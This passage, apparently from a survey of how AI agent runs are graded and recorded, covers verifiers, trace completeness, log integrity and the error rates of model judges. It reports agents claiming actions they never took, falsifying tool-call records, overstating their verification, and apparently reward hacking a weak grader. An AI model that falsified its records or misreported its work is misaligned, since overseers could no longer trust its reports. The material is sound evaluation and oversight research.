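Forcing a choice between pass and fail can hide a lot of uncertainty on one benchmark and none on another. AndroidWorld's stored files often lacked the phone's state after the run, so the evidence is compatible with both the reported success rate of 61.0 per cent and a rate of 15.9 per cent. In tau3-retail, nearly every run could be decided, and the reported score was too high. Its grader could accept runs in which a required action had failed or the data were inconsistent. AppWorld's files were enough to decide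 every run, and the results matched its reported score.

### Separating what happened from what can be claimed now

The evidence for a verdict can become unusable after the verdict is issued. A company might replace the program that checked the run or lose a file. AgentEval, Gao's assessment system, therefore separates three questions: what the agent did, whether that satisfied the task contract, and what conclusion the evidence supports today. The answer to the third can change even though what the agent did stays the same.

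AgentEval stores each verdict in a record with the agent's configuration, the contract, the conditions of the run, the evidence, the result of each check and the versions of the task and checker. The record also contains digests, short codes computed from the contents of files, which reveal whether a file has changed. When someone reopens a report, AgentEval tests whether the evidence is intact and still belongs to this run, contract and checker. If a test fails, for example because a file is missing, AgentEval withholds the current report but does not change the original verdict.

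Gao edited six such records in eight ways each, making 48 faulty versions. A simpler check that relied on digests alone accepted 36 of them. In some of these, Gao had replaced the task specification and computed a new digest, so the digest was correct but the specification belonged to a different assessment. AgentEval's full set of tests rejected all 48. Gao chose the faults, so this experiment shows that the system catches the mistakes its designer anticipated.

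The main experiment consisted of 32 runs by agents built on two models, working in simulated workplaces. Some tasks tested whether the agent respected permissions, and others tested whether it handled a refund correctly after a fault. In the rest, the agent had to ask a document's owner for information and wait for a trusted reply before creating the document. Thirty runs finished. The other two stopped when the agent reused an identifier for a request with different contents, and Gao reported them separately.

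| Check applied to the 30 complete runs | Pass | Fail | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full contract | 23 | 2 | 5 |
| Goal only | 23 | 7 | not available |

All five undetermined runs were document tasks in which Gao withheld the owner's reply. The agents correctly asked for the information but received no trusted answer. A check that tests only whether the goal was met counts these runs as failures, the same as runs in which the agent never asked.

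Recovering missing logs would not settle these five cases, because the contract doesn't define what the agent should produce if it gets no reply. Gao therefore warns that the range from 23 to 28 successes out of 30 (76.7 to 93.3 per cent) shows only how many labels are unresolved and does not bound a true success rate. Someone who asks only whether the document was ready can still say it was not.

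A separately written checker agreed with AgentEval on all 30 runs, but only after a correction. Its first version required a receipt for every action, including actions the system had refused to carry out. Gao fixed this after seeing the results and applied the fix to all 32 runs, which changed whether six of them qualified for assessment. The reason for the fix is sound, but the perfect agreement would be stronger evidence if no fix had been needed. Both checkers also followed the same written contracts, so their agreement can't reveal a requirement missing from those contracts.

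### From an agent's claims to a certificate

Gao's contracts exist before the run, but many tasks come with only a short instruction. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to work out the requirements and collect the evidence after the run. The models have six roles, and an ordinary program coordinates them and computes the verdict by fixed rules.

1. The first model turns the run into a graph of claims, showing which claims depend on which others. It does this before any checking, so that the results cannot influence what the verifier examines. The final claim is that the agent delivered what the task required.
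2. A second model lists the checks that each claim must pass. For the final claim, it sees only the instruction and basic information about the starting conditions. The agent's account, trace and files are hidden from it, so the agent can't replace the real goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given.
3. A third model looks for faults in the list. It tries to describe a situation in which every check passes but the claim is false, which would reveal a missing check, or one in which the claim is true but a check fails, which would reveal an excessive demand.
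4. For each check, one model proposes a procedure, another carries it out, and a third reviews whether the evidence is adequate. The procedure may involve running a program, inspecting a file or using a proof tool. A crash or an unfinished check never counts in the agent's favour.
5. The program combines the results into a certificate that contains the claims, checks, evidence and verdict, so that other people can inspect the evidence and repeat the checks.

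The possible verdicts are "verified", "supported", "partial", "unverified" and "refuted". "Supported" means every required check held, but some of the evidence relied on stated assumptions. "Partial" means the verifier could not run at least one check, but every check it could run held. Refuting a claim requires conclusive evidence.

The trace alone can never establish the final outcome. Each check specifies whether the trace is enough or whether the verifier must examine the delivered files and environment. If every check on the final claim relies on the trace, the verdict is "unverified", even if all the checks pass. For example, a trace may show that an agent saved a report, but a later command could have overwritten it, so someone has to open the folder to confirm that the report exists.

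Sun and colleagues tested the verifier on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. They had five recorded runs of each task and rebuilt each run's final state by replaying its commands. The verifier had to rank the best run first. Only 36 tasks had both passing and failing runs, so only those meaningfully tested the ranking. The verifier ranked a passing run first on 30 of these, compared with 24 for LLM-as-a-Verifier, which used the same language model but scored runs from the trace alone.

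The advantage over the best competitor is smaller. LLM-as-a-Verifier's developers reported a result equivalent to about 28 of the 36, using another model and a different scoring method. A tie for first place also counted as correct if it included a passing run, which may have helped a method with only a few possible verdicts. Checking each run took tens of minutes, while an agent typically needed about three minutes to do the task.

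### A rewarded run that broke the task's condition

One certificate contradicted the benchmark's own grader. The task was to write fast code that finds the dominant eigenvalue λ of a matrix A (the one with the largest magnitude) and a matching eigenvector v. The instruction required Av to equal λv within a standard numerical tolerance.

For two-by-two matrices, the agent's code calculated part of the eigenvector v by subtracting the top-left entry, a, from the eigenvalue λ. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one in which λ and a were so large and so close together that the computer stored them as the same number. The subtraction gave zero, and the second components of Av and λv, which should be equal, came out as 0.53 and 0. A standard routine handled this matrix correctly.

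The benchmark had awarded the run full marks, but its correctness tests used only one matrix of each size, and its speed test didn't check the answers. The verdict "refuted" is well supported, since anyone can repeat the failed calculation. Sun and colleagues also call the run reward hacking, which is less certain. The agent delivered the code even though its own tests had revealed a failure of this type. But the trace shows that the agent was trying to meet the task's speed requirement, which doesn't prove that it meant to exploit the grader.

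### Recomputing a claim from the evidence

A record can contain a number without containing what anyone needs to check it. ClaimReceipt, Zhu and Chang's system, accepts a claim only if a verifier can calculate it again from the retained evidence. Their experiments used a simulated hotel market, in which a buyer's gain from a purchase is

gain = value of the room to her − price − value of her best alternative

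If a room costs 100 and the buyer's best alternative is worth a net 10 to her, she gains 20 by taking the room if she values it at 130, but only 5 if she values it at 115. The conversation with the seller could be identical in both cases, so a reader can't use it to check a transcript's closing line of "gain: 20".

Zhu and Chang tested whether several kinds of record could settle twelve claims. Eight claims concerned individual sales, such as the buyer's gain, and four concerned the experiment as a whole, such as whether two groups of sales followed the same procedure. A transcript with the reported outcome was not enough to settle any of the twelve. A full record of one sale settled six. The ClaimReceipt format settled all twelve, which is unsurprising because Zhu and Chang designed it for these claims.

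The verifier also checked 1,392 earlier records. It recalculated 600 sales by scripted sellers from start to finish, and every result matched. For the other 792, it started from the recorded offers, because asking a language model again might produce a different offer. ClaimReceipt can therefore confirm what followed from a model's output, but not that the model would produce the same output again.

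Even a complete record of one run cannot show whether someone ran the agent five times and kept the best result. ClaimReceipt therefore requires a signed list of the planned runs before the first one starts. In a test with 30 planned sales, Zhu and Chang withheld one final record, and the verifier reported that coverage was inconclusive. When they withheld the private information about buyers, all eight claims about individual sales became inconclusive, although the results still appeared in the public records. To recompute such claims, an auditor must see data that the buyer might prefer to keep private.

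### Whether "undetermined" avoids a decision

Critics object that this view lets a grader call any awkward run undetermined. An agent's developer might even benefit from poor records, since a missing log can leave a failure unproven.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) allows a check to report that it could not judge only if someone called the check incorrectly or if an "anchor" file that the check relies on is missing or unreadable. If the agent's own work is empty or malformed, the check must reject it, because the absence of anything to check counts as a finding. This rule prevents an agent from avoiding a fail by delivering nothing. It is less suitable for a gap in an outside company's log, which may not be the agent's fault.

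Some systems force a decision once they run out of time. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) counts a criterion as unmet if it is still unresolved when the budget runs out, and marks it as missing evidence. This protects against false passes but causes more false fails. Without the marker, a reader can't distinguish a criterion that was shown to be unmet from one that was never resolved.

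Publishing the bounds also reduces the benefit of losing evidence. Losing the record of a failed run raises the upper bound but does not change the lower bound, and losing the record of a successful run reduces the lower bound. Developers therefore have no reason to lose records when buyers compare agents by their lower bounds. Gao also reports the share of runs with a definite verdict, which would be zero for a grader that never reached one.

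A single run gives no rate to publish, but a grader can still be held accountable by having to name the missing fact and the evidence that would settle it. How to act until that evidence is available is a separate decision.

A harder objection is that no evidence rules out every alternative. Someone could have forged the database, the provider's log and the bank statement, so a grader who demanded certainty would call every run undetermined. The view therefore needs a standard of proof. Gao assumes that the software recording the run is trustworthy, while Sun and colleagues list the assumptions behind each "supported" verdict. *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier for agents that operate computers, normally needs two matching refutations to mark a requirement unmet in a live environment. Requiring more refutations makes those verdicts more reliable but leaves more runs undecided.

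Another objection is that "undetermined" leaves out how likely the run is to have succeeded. If that probability is 97 per cent, the user would like to know. A grader can report the probability next to the verdict, but must still choose how much evidence is enough for a pass. That choice should depend on the harm a wrong verdict would cause, and the three-valued definition doesn't specify how to make it.

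### Requirements written by fallible models

A three-valued verdict protects against missing evidence but not against a wrong requirement. In two of Sun and colleagues' six misses on Terminal-Bench, for example, the verifier could not run the decisive checks and returned "unverified". In the other four, it returned a definite verdict that disagreed with the benchmark.

In two of these, the verifier accepted a failing run because its checks relied on the agent's own output. In a database recovery task, for example, the verifier compared the result with the database that the agent itself had repaired. In the other two, it rejected the only passing run because it read the instruction too literally. One agent had imported sys, a standard Python module, when the instruction named only three other packages.

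Sun and colleagues repeated selected cases with a stronger model in every role. The stronger model corrected some mistakes, including one in which the first model had rejected a successful run because a damaged record was missing a line. But it made the same mistakes about the repaired database and the sys import. Better models may therefore help more with finding evidence than with understanding what a task requires.

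Carefully written rules can also mean different things to different readers. Zhu and Chang gave a language model ClaimReceipt's specification and eleven test cases, and its answers matched the verifier's in only three. The test is weak evidence, both because it used one model and because Zhu and Chang had changed the procedure after the first attempt produced no answer. They nevertheless concluded that their specification was still ambiguous.

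Defenders of the view can reply that a certificate makes such mistakes easier to find. A reader who sees "must not import sys" among the requirements can strike it out and reconsider the verdict, which a bare score of 0.4 would not allow. This advantage depends on someone reading the certificate. An unread certificate may do harm if its length makes a wrong verdict look more trustworthy.

### The refund run judged by its evidence

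If the shop made confirmation part of the task, the refund run failed, because one established violation is enough to fail a run. This verdict assumes that the trace covers the whole conversation, since a missing section could have contained the confirmation.

If the task was only to refund 80 euros exactly once, the verdict is undetermined, because the evidence establishes neither success nor failure. The provider's log is missing two minutes, so the provider could have paid once, twice or not at all.

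If the provider or the customer's bank later settles the question, the shop should record a new, dated verdict and keep the old one, which was correct for the evidence available then. The shop should record separately that the agent opened the other customer's record, since the trace establishes this regardless of what happened to the payment.

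## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

The shop's only evidence that its agent skipped the confirmation is that the trace contains no request for one. If the recording stopped for a while, the agent may have asked during the gap. The shop has stronger evidence that the agent opened another customer's record, because one genuine entry establishes that no matter how much of the trace is missing. In general, a gap mainly weakens conclusions that something did not happen, while a false entry can support a wrong conclusion of any kind.

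Nearly every view of success depends on the quality of the record. An outcome check needs accurate snapshots, a process check needs the trace, and a success rate counts verdicts based on one or the other. The exception is when a customer accepts the refund because she can see the money in her account.

### What a trace contains by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. These formats divide a program's activity into spans, each describing one timed operation. For an agent, one span can cover a whole request, with further spans for each model call and tool call.

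OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the details that an agent's span may carry, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools. Many of the details are "opt-in", so the recording software leaves them out unless a developer asks for them. The table shows the conventions as of April 2026, when they were still under development. OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository, according to a notice headed *Generative AI semantic conventions*.

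| Evidence | Treatment in the conventions | A question that may depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | included if available | Did a different version of the model handle the request? |
| Settings such as temperature | recommended | Could a rerun use the same settings? |
| Standing instructions and messages | opt-in | Did the agent ask the customer to confirm? |
| Name and time of each tool call, and any error | included | Did the agent call the refund tool? |
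| Arguments and results of each tool call | opt-in | Which order did the agent refund, and how much? |
| The model's reasoning | no separate field, at most part of the messages | Why did the agent open the other record? |
| Sub-agents' work | separate spans, if their software records them | Which agent opened the record? |
| Permissions in force | no field | Was the agent allowed to open it? |
| State before and after the run | no field | Did the refund exist before the run? |

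By default, a trace of the refund run would show when the agent called the refund tool and whether the call ended in an error. It would not show the amount or the order number, because both are arguments. Nor would it show whose record the agent opened or whether it asked for confirmation. The shop can therefore make its two complaints about the agent's conduct only if a developer switched on the opt-in fields before the run.

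These defaults are reasonable because, as OpenTelemetry points out, prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, so storing them can be expensive or conflict with privacy rules. For live systems with this problem, it recommends keeping the contents in separate storage with its own access controls and putting a reference to them in the trace. An investigator then needs both the trace and the contents, and the trace may outlast the contents. Developers may also shorten or filter messages, so a field can be present but incomplete. Some systems trace only a sample of runs, so a particular run may have no trace.

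Even a simple field such as the provider's name can be wrong. Several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the recording software may enter "openai" when another company's model answered. OpenTelemetry suggests using the server's address and the names of the requested and responding models to work out which system replied. The responding model's name is usually more specific. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding model is "gpt-4-0613".

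Some model providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. The scaffold never receives the full text, so no setting can recover it. This loss matters more for finding out why an agent acted than for establishing what it did, and even the full text may not explain why.

Permissions and snapshots need separate arrangements. A successful tool call shows that the system let the agent open a record, but not that the shop's rules allowed it. If an administrator changes the agent's permissions before the review, the reviewer can no longer look up which ones applied during the run. Someone also has to take the first snapshot before the run starts, when nobody knows whether there will be a dispute.

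### How long records last

Cloudflare, which hosts other companies' websites and software, offers a tracing service for agents. According to its documentation, what the service stores by default depends on which tool the developer uses to connect the agent. Think and wrapAISDK() store messages and tool contents only if the developer turns this on, while Flue stores them unless the developer turns it off. The same dashboard can therefore list one agent with its messages and tool contents and another without them.

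Even with full recording, Cloudflare may cut off long messages, reasoning, arguments and results. It warns that traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation". Cloudflare keeps traces for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan, but developers can send them to another system for longer storage.

Faults often take longer than that to appear. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied merged pull requests and found that about half of the later fixes came after the first week, by which time a seven-day trace would be gone. A customer who checks for her refund on a monthly bank statement could easily be too late as well.

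The European Union's AI Act will require longer retention for some systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Articles 19 and 26, as adopted in 2024, require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

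These duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them. *Article 12*, a page on the unofficial guide artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the new dates. High-risk systems under Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and exam marking, must comply from 2 December 2027. Those under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

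An agent that issues refunds for an online shop is probably not high-risk, so these articles would not require the shop to keep anything. An event log also does not have to contain the full text of every message, so a company could comply with Article 12 and still lack the evidence to decide whether a particular run succeeded.

### Why a service-side log is stronger

The trace comes from the scaffold, the same software that runs the agent. If the scaffold's recorder fails, the agent keeps acting but its actions are no longer recorded. If the agent writes a script that contacts the payment provider directly, the scaffold may record only that the agent ran a script. In both cases, the provider's own log would contain any payment the agent made, and the agent cannot edit that log unless its login allows it.

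A service-side log can also show events missing from a trace that accurately records the responses the scaffold received. Suppose the scaffold requests a refund of 80 euros, receives no reply in time and sends the request again. The trace will show one failed call and one successful one. If the first request reached the provider and only the reply was lost, the provider's log will show two payments of 80 euros.

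Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, built a benchmark of 300 tasks with three separate sources of evidence: a trace, service-side logs and a snapshot of the final state. Before a run that needs outside services, such as a mail server or a customer database, the benchmark's software starts simulated versions outside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. Each service records every request it receives, with its parameters, in its own log. The software also keeps the trace outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot see it. It takes the snapshot after the agent has stopped, and only then brings in the grading scripts and reference answers.

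A grader with these channels does not have to believe the agent's own account. Ye and colleagues examined 648 model-task pairs in which the agent had failed all three attempts. A language model classified the main fault in 2.5 per cent of these pairs as the agent reporting an action it had never carried out.

Ye and colleagues also tested a grader without two of the channels, the service-side logs and the snapshots. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the source code of the benchmark's own grader. In more than 2,000 runs by agents built on five models, the benchmark's grader had found 27 safety violations, such as an unauthorised transaction or an irreversible action before confirmation, and 118 cases in which an agent coped badly with errors from the services. Gemini missed 12 of the 27 violations (44 per cent) and 15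 of the 118 other cases (13 per cent). When the researchers added runs by nine more models, Gemini missed 37 of 96 violations in total (38.5 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 29.4 to 48.5).

The language model still missed the same 12 violations when it also received the complete service-side logs, which suggests that missing logs were not the cause. In that test it also missed one more of the other cases and raised two false alarms in 50 clean runs. The benchmark's grader did better because it is a program that compares tool calls and log entries with written rules, such as a rule against emailing a recipient whom the task never authorised. The language model did not apply the same rules reliably. Two people reviewed the 12 disputed violations without knowing which grader had reported them, and the final human verdict agreed with the benchmark every time.

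Service-side logs are most useful when the trace is missing or wrong, but the researchers did not test them under those conditions. Claw-Eval's traces were complete and out of the agents' reach, so the logs presumably repeated much of what the traces already contained.

A mail server's log contains nothing about payments, so a reviewer may need logs from several companies, some of which may refuse to provide them. Logs of received requests, like those in Claw-Eval, do not show that the service carried the requests out. In a live service, many agents and employees may also share one login, in which case the reviewer needs an identifier that appears in both the trace and the log to tell which entries belong to the run.

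### Digests and append-only storage

A record can be complete when the run ends and still change before anyone reads it. Developers can guard against this with digests, the short codes that Gao's AgentEval uses to detect changed files. To protect a whole log, they can link the digests in a chain. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the entries in order, and H is the function that computes a digest, the digest after entry i is

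hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Each digest depends on the new entry and the previous digest, and therefore on the entire log up to that point. If someone changes a refund in the fifth entry from 80 to 800 euros, h₅ changes, and so does every digest after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest digest from before the change can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches.

Without that copy, the chain offers much less protection. A person who controls the whole log can falsify an entry and recompute all the later digests, leaving the chain consistent. They could also remove the last three of 40 entries, and the remaining 37 would still form a valid chain. The shop should send the final digest to someone outside its control, such as another company, as soon as the run ends.

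Append-only storage accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones or their deletion. Reviewers don't have to compute anything, but they have to trust whoever runs the storage, since an administrator may be able to lift the restriction.

Neither method tests whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the scaffold records a refund of 80 euros and the provider pays 800, both methods will preserve the wrong amount. They also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the digest matches the copy held elsewhere, the reviewer knows only that the log has not changed since the shop sent the copy.

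### Altered transcripts in a real investigation

Agents sometimes falsify their own records. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which covers OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and estimate that agents had deliberately falsified tool calls in more than 7 per cent of them. Digests would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the software recorded them.

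All the successful falsifications that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They also searched for subtler cases and for transcripts with many falsified tool calls, but found none. Skilful falsifications are hard to find, however, so the 7 per cent is best read as a minimum for these transcripts. It is not an estimate for ordinary runs, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts from searches for agents connected with the incident. Some agents also wanted to edit or delete entries afterwards. The investigators found no case where one succeeded, but they could not rule it out.

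Far more of the transcripts were incomplete than falsified. Most were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown share ended too early. The transcripts did not give the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct approximate times. They saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, but they also relied on its assurance that it had not.

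Wijk and colleagues could estimate how much was missing from the transcripts because they also had a copy of the message board the agents used to communicate. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. After allowing for gaps within the transcripts, they believe they had slightly over 90 per cent of that activity.

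These defects barely weaken the finding that many agents cooperated, because it rests on hundreds of transcripts and on the messages themselves. They matter more for a conclusion about one agent. If an action doesn't appear in that agent's transcript, it may have been in the missing part. Even when the action does appear, a careful investigator would want to confirm it in another record.

### What would settle the point for one run

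A reviewer of a single run can do the same on a smaller scale and check every action instead of a sample. The record is good enough for a verdict if it passes five tests:

1. The recording software kept the contents of messages and tool calls and did not shorten them.
2. The trace runs from the instruction to the final message, and its entries have unbroken numbering.
3. Every action in the trace that used an outside service matches an entry in that service's log, and every entry for this run in the log matches an action in the trace.
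4. The matched actions account for every difference between the snapshots from before and after the run.
5. The agent could not write to the service-side log or the snapshots, and each record matches a digest that somebody else has held since the run ended.

If a record passes all five tests, a false entry about a payment could go undetected only if the shop's records and the provider's were wrong in the same way. This is unlikely unless one person or one fault could affect both. The tests are weaker for actions that use no outside service and change no data, such as reading a file on the agent's own computer, because the reviewer may have only the trace.

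Many records will fail one of the tests, but a failure matters only if it affects the fact in dispute. In the refund run, the shop can probably settle whether the agent asked for confirmation. A scaffold typically sends the model the conversation so far with each new query, so the last prompt should repeat everything before it. If the trace contains that prompt in full, a request for confirmation missing from the middle of the trace would still appear there, unless the scaffold had shortened the history. The chat service that carried messages to the customer may have its own log. If neither the full prompt nor that log contains a request for confirmation, the agent didn't ask for it.

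The trace cannot fill the two-minute gap in the payment provider's log because it contains only what the shop's side sent and received. If the provider numbers payments as it makes them, the shop could check the numbers on either side of the gap. If they are 5,210 and 5,211, the provider made no payments in those two minutes. If they are 5,210 and 5,214, three payments are missing from the log, and one or more of them may be the customer's refund. The shop would then need the provider's list of completed payments or the customer's bank statement to find out.

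## Whether those who read the record judge correctly

A complete and unaltered trace is useful only if someone reads it correctly. A reader who skims past the point where the refund agent should have asked for confirmation will record a success, just as if that part of the trace were missing. Few organisations can pay people to read every run, so many give the trace to another language model, known as a judge. Model judges and human reviewers both make mistakes, and researchers can measure how often by comparing their verdicts with carefully checked labels.

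### How a language model judges a run

A judge receives a prompt that contains the task, a version of the trace, one or more questions and often a rubric, which is a list of criteria to apply. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) built a typical judge for agents that use websites in *AgentRewardBench*. It reads the user's request, the agent's actions with the reasoning behind each, and the final web page, as a screenshot or a text outline of its elements. It then answers three questions: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated itself without making progress.

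A long run may not fit into a prompt, and the choice of what to leave out affects the verdict. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that operate phones. A judge built on GPT-5-mini assessed 91.2 per cent of runs correctly when it received 16 fairly sharp screenshots from each, and 86.6 per cent when it received 192 very blurred ones at about the same cost.

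### Counting a judge's errors

A table that compares a judge's verdicts with trusted labels is called a confusion matrix. The one below covers 292 runs by web agents, with labels from the experts who worked on AgentRewardBench. The judge is Kev-4B, a small model that returns decisions without writing out its reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports its results as percentages, which imply these counts:

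| | Judge's verdict: success | Judge's verdict: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' label: success | 81 | 11 |
| Experts' label: failure | 43 | 157 |

The judge made 43 false passes and 11 false fails. Its precision, the share of its passes that were real successes, was 81 out of 124, or 65.3 per cent. Its recall, the share of real successes that it passed, was 81 out of 92, or 88.0 per cent.

Another model in the comparison, Jev 1.14, passed only 56 runs, of which 49 had succeeded. Its precision was higher, at 87.5 per cent, but its recall was only 53.3 per cent. Jev 1.14 agreed with the experts on 242 of the 292 runs and the other model on 238, so a reader could not tell from accuracy alone that Jev 1.14 is strict and the other model lenient. A shop that loses money on every false pass would want Jev 1.14.

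Raw agreement can also be high by chance. If nearly all runs fail, two graders who reject almost everything will usually agree, even if neither has read the traces. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of runs on which the graders agreed, and p_e is the share expected if each grader kept the same overall pass rate but chose which runs to pass at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For Kev-4B, p_o is 81.5 per cent and p_e is 52.8 per cent, so kappa is 0.61.

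In *AgentLTL* (2026), a language model and an automatic measure were each used to assess whether the traces of 1,917 runs supported the agents' answers. The model accepted 6.4 per cent of the answers and the automatic measure accepted 20.9 per cent. They agreed on 77.6 per cent of the runs, but at those rates they would have agreed on about 75 per cent by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

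### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues compared the verdicts of 12 judges with labels that six experts gave to 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8 per cent and a recall of 83.1 per cent, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed according to the experts. The benchmarks' own scripts had a higher precision, 83.8 per cent, but a recall of only 55.9 per cent. About one in six of the runs the scripts passed had therefore failed according to the experts. The audit by Dong and colleagues could not provide such an estimate of false passes.

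Side effects were much harder to judge. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini flagged a run for possible side effects, the experts agreed only about 7 per cent of the time. Such a judge would be little help in deciding whether the refund agent did harm by opening another customer's record.

Newer judges seem to be stricter. On the 292 runs in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the judges that generate text, which included GPT-5.6, had a precision of 77 to 89 per cent and a recall of 35 to 65 per cent. The comparison with 2025 is rough, because these runs came from only three of the benchmarks. The judges also received no screenshots, although almost a third of the runs came from a benchmark that requires agents to interpret images. Each judge passed a run if it estimated the probability of success to be above 0.5. With a lower threshold, the judges would have recognised more real successes but also passed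 more failures.

Wang and colleagues tested six ways of setting up a judge with five models, on 931 runs by phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76.4 to 90.9 per cent, and a simple prompt with a sample of screenshots did about as well as the more elaborate methods, or better. The kind of mistake depended on the model. With GPT-5-mini, 48 runs were misjudged by at least four of five judging methods. Of these, 30 were false fails, often because the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence of success. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78 such runs, including 71 false passes. The Qwen judges often accepted partial results or overlooked a condition, such as that a car park had to be the nearest one.

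Judges do better on narrower questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents respect a user's preferences, a judge decided whether each run met individual criteria. The judge agreed with people on 95.7 per cent of the criteria in 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.89.

Human labels contain errors too. In Wang and colleagues' study, two people labelling the same run agreed 88.4 per cent of the time before discussing it. If they made mistakes equally often and independently, each was right about 94 per cent of the time. The best judge, at 90.9 per cent, was probably a little less accurate than one careful person. Even careful people disagree about some runs. In *ScopeBench* (2026), five people decided whether agents had stayed within the limits of their assignment, and they were unanimous on only 68 of 100 runs. A model judge matched them on 67 of those 68, so most of its disagreements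 with the majority were on runs that the people also disagreed about.

### What the judge reads and what it is asked

A judge cannot detect a fault that leaves no trace in its prompt, but its results may make it look as if it can. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, demonstrated this with a simulated refund desk. A scripted agent handled each request correctly. Mohammadi then changed one step to make a faulty version, in which, for example, the agent issued a refund without the required eligibility check. The judges had to flag the faulty runs in a set of 300 faulty and 100 correct runs.

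| Judge | What it read | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Difference between paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | request and final reply | 61.3% | 33.0% | 16.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | every step | 85.7% | 0.0% | 82.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | every step | 99.0% | 100.0% | −1.2 points |

The 61.3 per cent detection rate overstates the judge's usefulness. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the correct version, so a judge that read only the request and the reply could not tell them apart. It flagged these faulty runs exactly as often as the correct versions. Mohammadi therefore recommends comparing each faulty run with its correct version, as in the last column. The Llama judge found nearly every fault only because it flagged almost every run, faulty or correct.

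The wording of the prompt also affects the score. The same Qwen model scored 100 points on the hidden faults when the prompt told it to check each step, and 69 when the prompt included every step but asked only about the reply. Even when told to check each step, the model flagged only 18 per cent of the runs in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply. These are small models from 2024, so current ones may do better.

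A rubric can also hide problems that a judge notices. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The system's automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart in 114. But the rubric had scores only for understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the judge deducted the marks under brand voice in 113 of the 114. The automatic check did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke one of a few fixed rules.

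The study covers a single product, and its authors work for the company that makes it, but the fault is easy to reproduce. If a shop's rubric includes only accuracy and politeness, the judge has nowhere to record that the agent skipped a confirmation.

### Biases towards certain texts and claims

Research that Mohammadi summarises has found that model judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text written by the same model as the judge. Most of this work concerned single answers, so it does not show how large the effects are when a judge reads a whole run.

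The order of presentation matters mainly when a judge compares two runs. The shop can ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and disregard a preference that changes. It can also use a judge from a different model family than the agent's, so that the judge isn't favoring its own family. *AgentLTL* similarly used a judge that was not one of the models being evaluated. A preference for longer reports is harder to control because a longer report may contain better evidence, but a rubric can limit credit to specific facts. Repeating the same question does little to correct a bias that affects every answer. In Mohammadi's test, a majority vote over three answers from the Qwen judge was no better than one answer.

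Judges also tend to accept what an agent claims. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.

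Removing the agent's reasoning from the prompt would prevent some of these mistakes but also remove useful information. When Wang and colleagues gave a GPT-5-mini judge three screenshots per run, adding the agent's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy from 87.1 to 88.8 per cent.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, used a language model to analyse more than 18,000 runs in which agents worked on astronomy and genomics problems. For each run, the model received the task, the complete log, the agent's final files, and facts that a program had calculated from the log and the score. They left in the agent's own reports, but the prompt marked these as "claims to confirm or contradict using the trace".

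This caution was justified, because the agents on average overestimated their scores. Telling them to verify their answers hardly changed what they did, and about three quarters of runs checked only the answer's format. So an agent that says it has verified its result may have checked only that the file has the right columns. The design gives the judge the evidence to test such statements, but someone still has to compare its verdicts with people's to find out how often it is right.

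### The 74 disagreements

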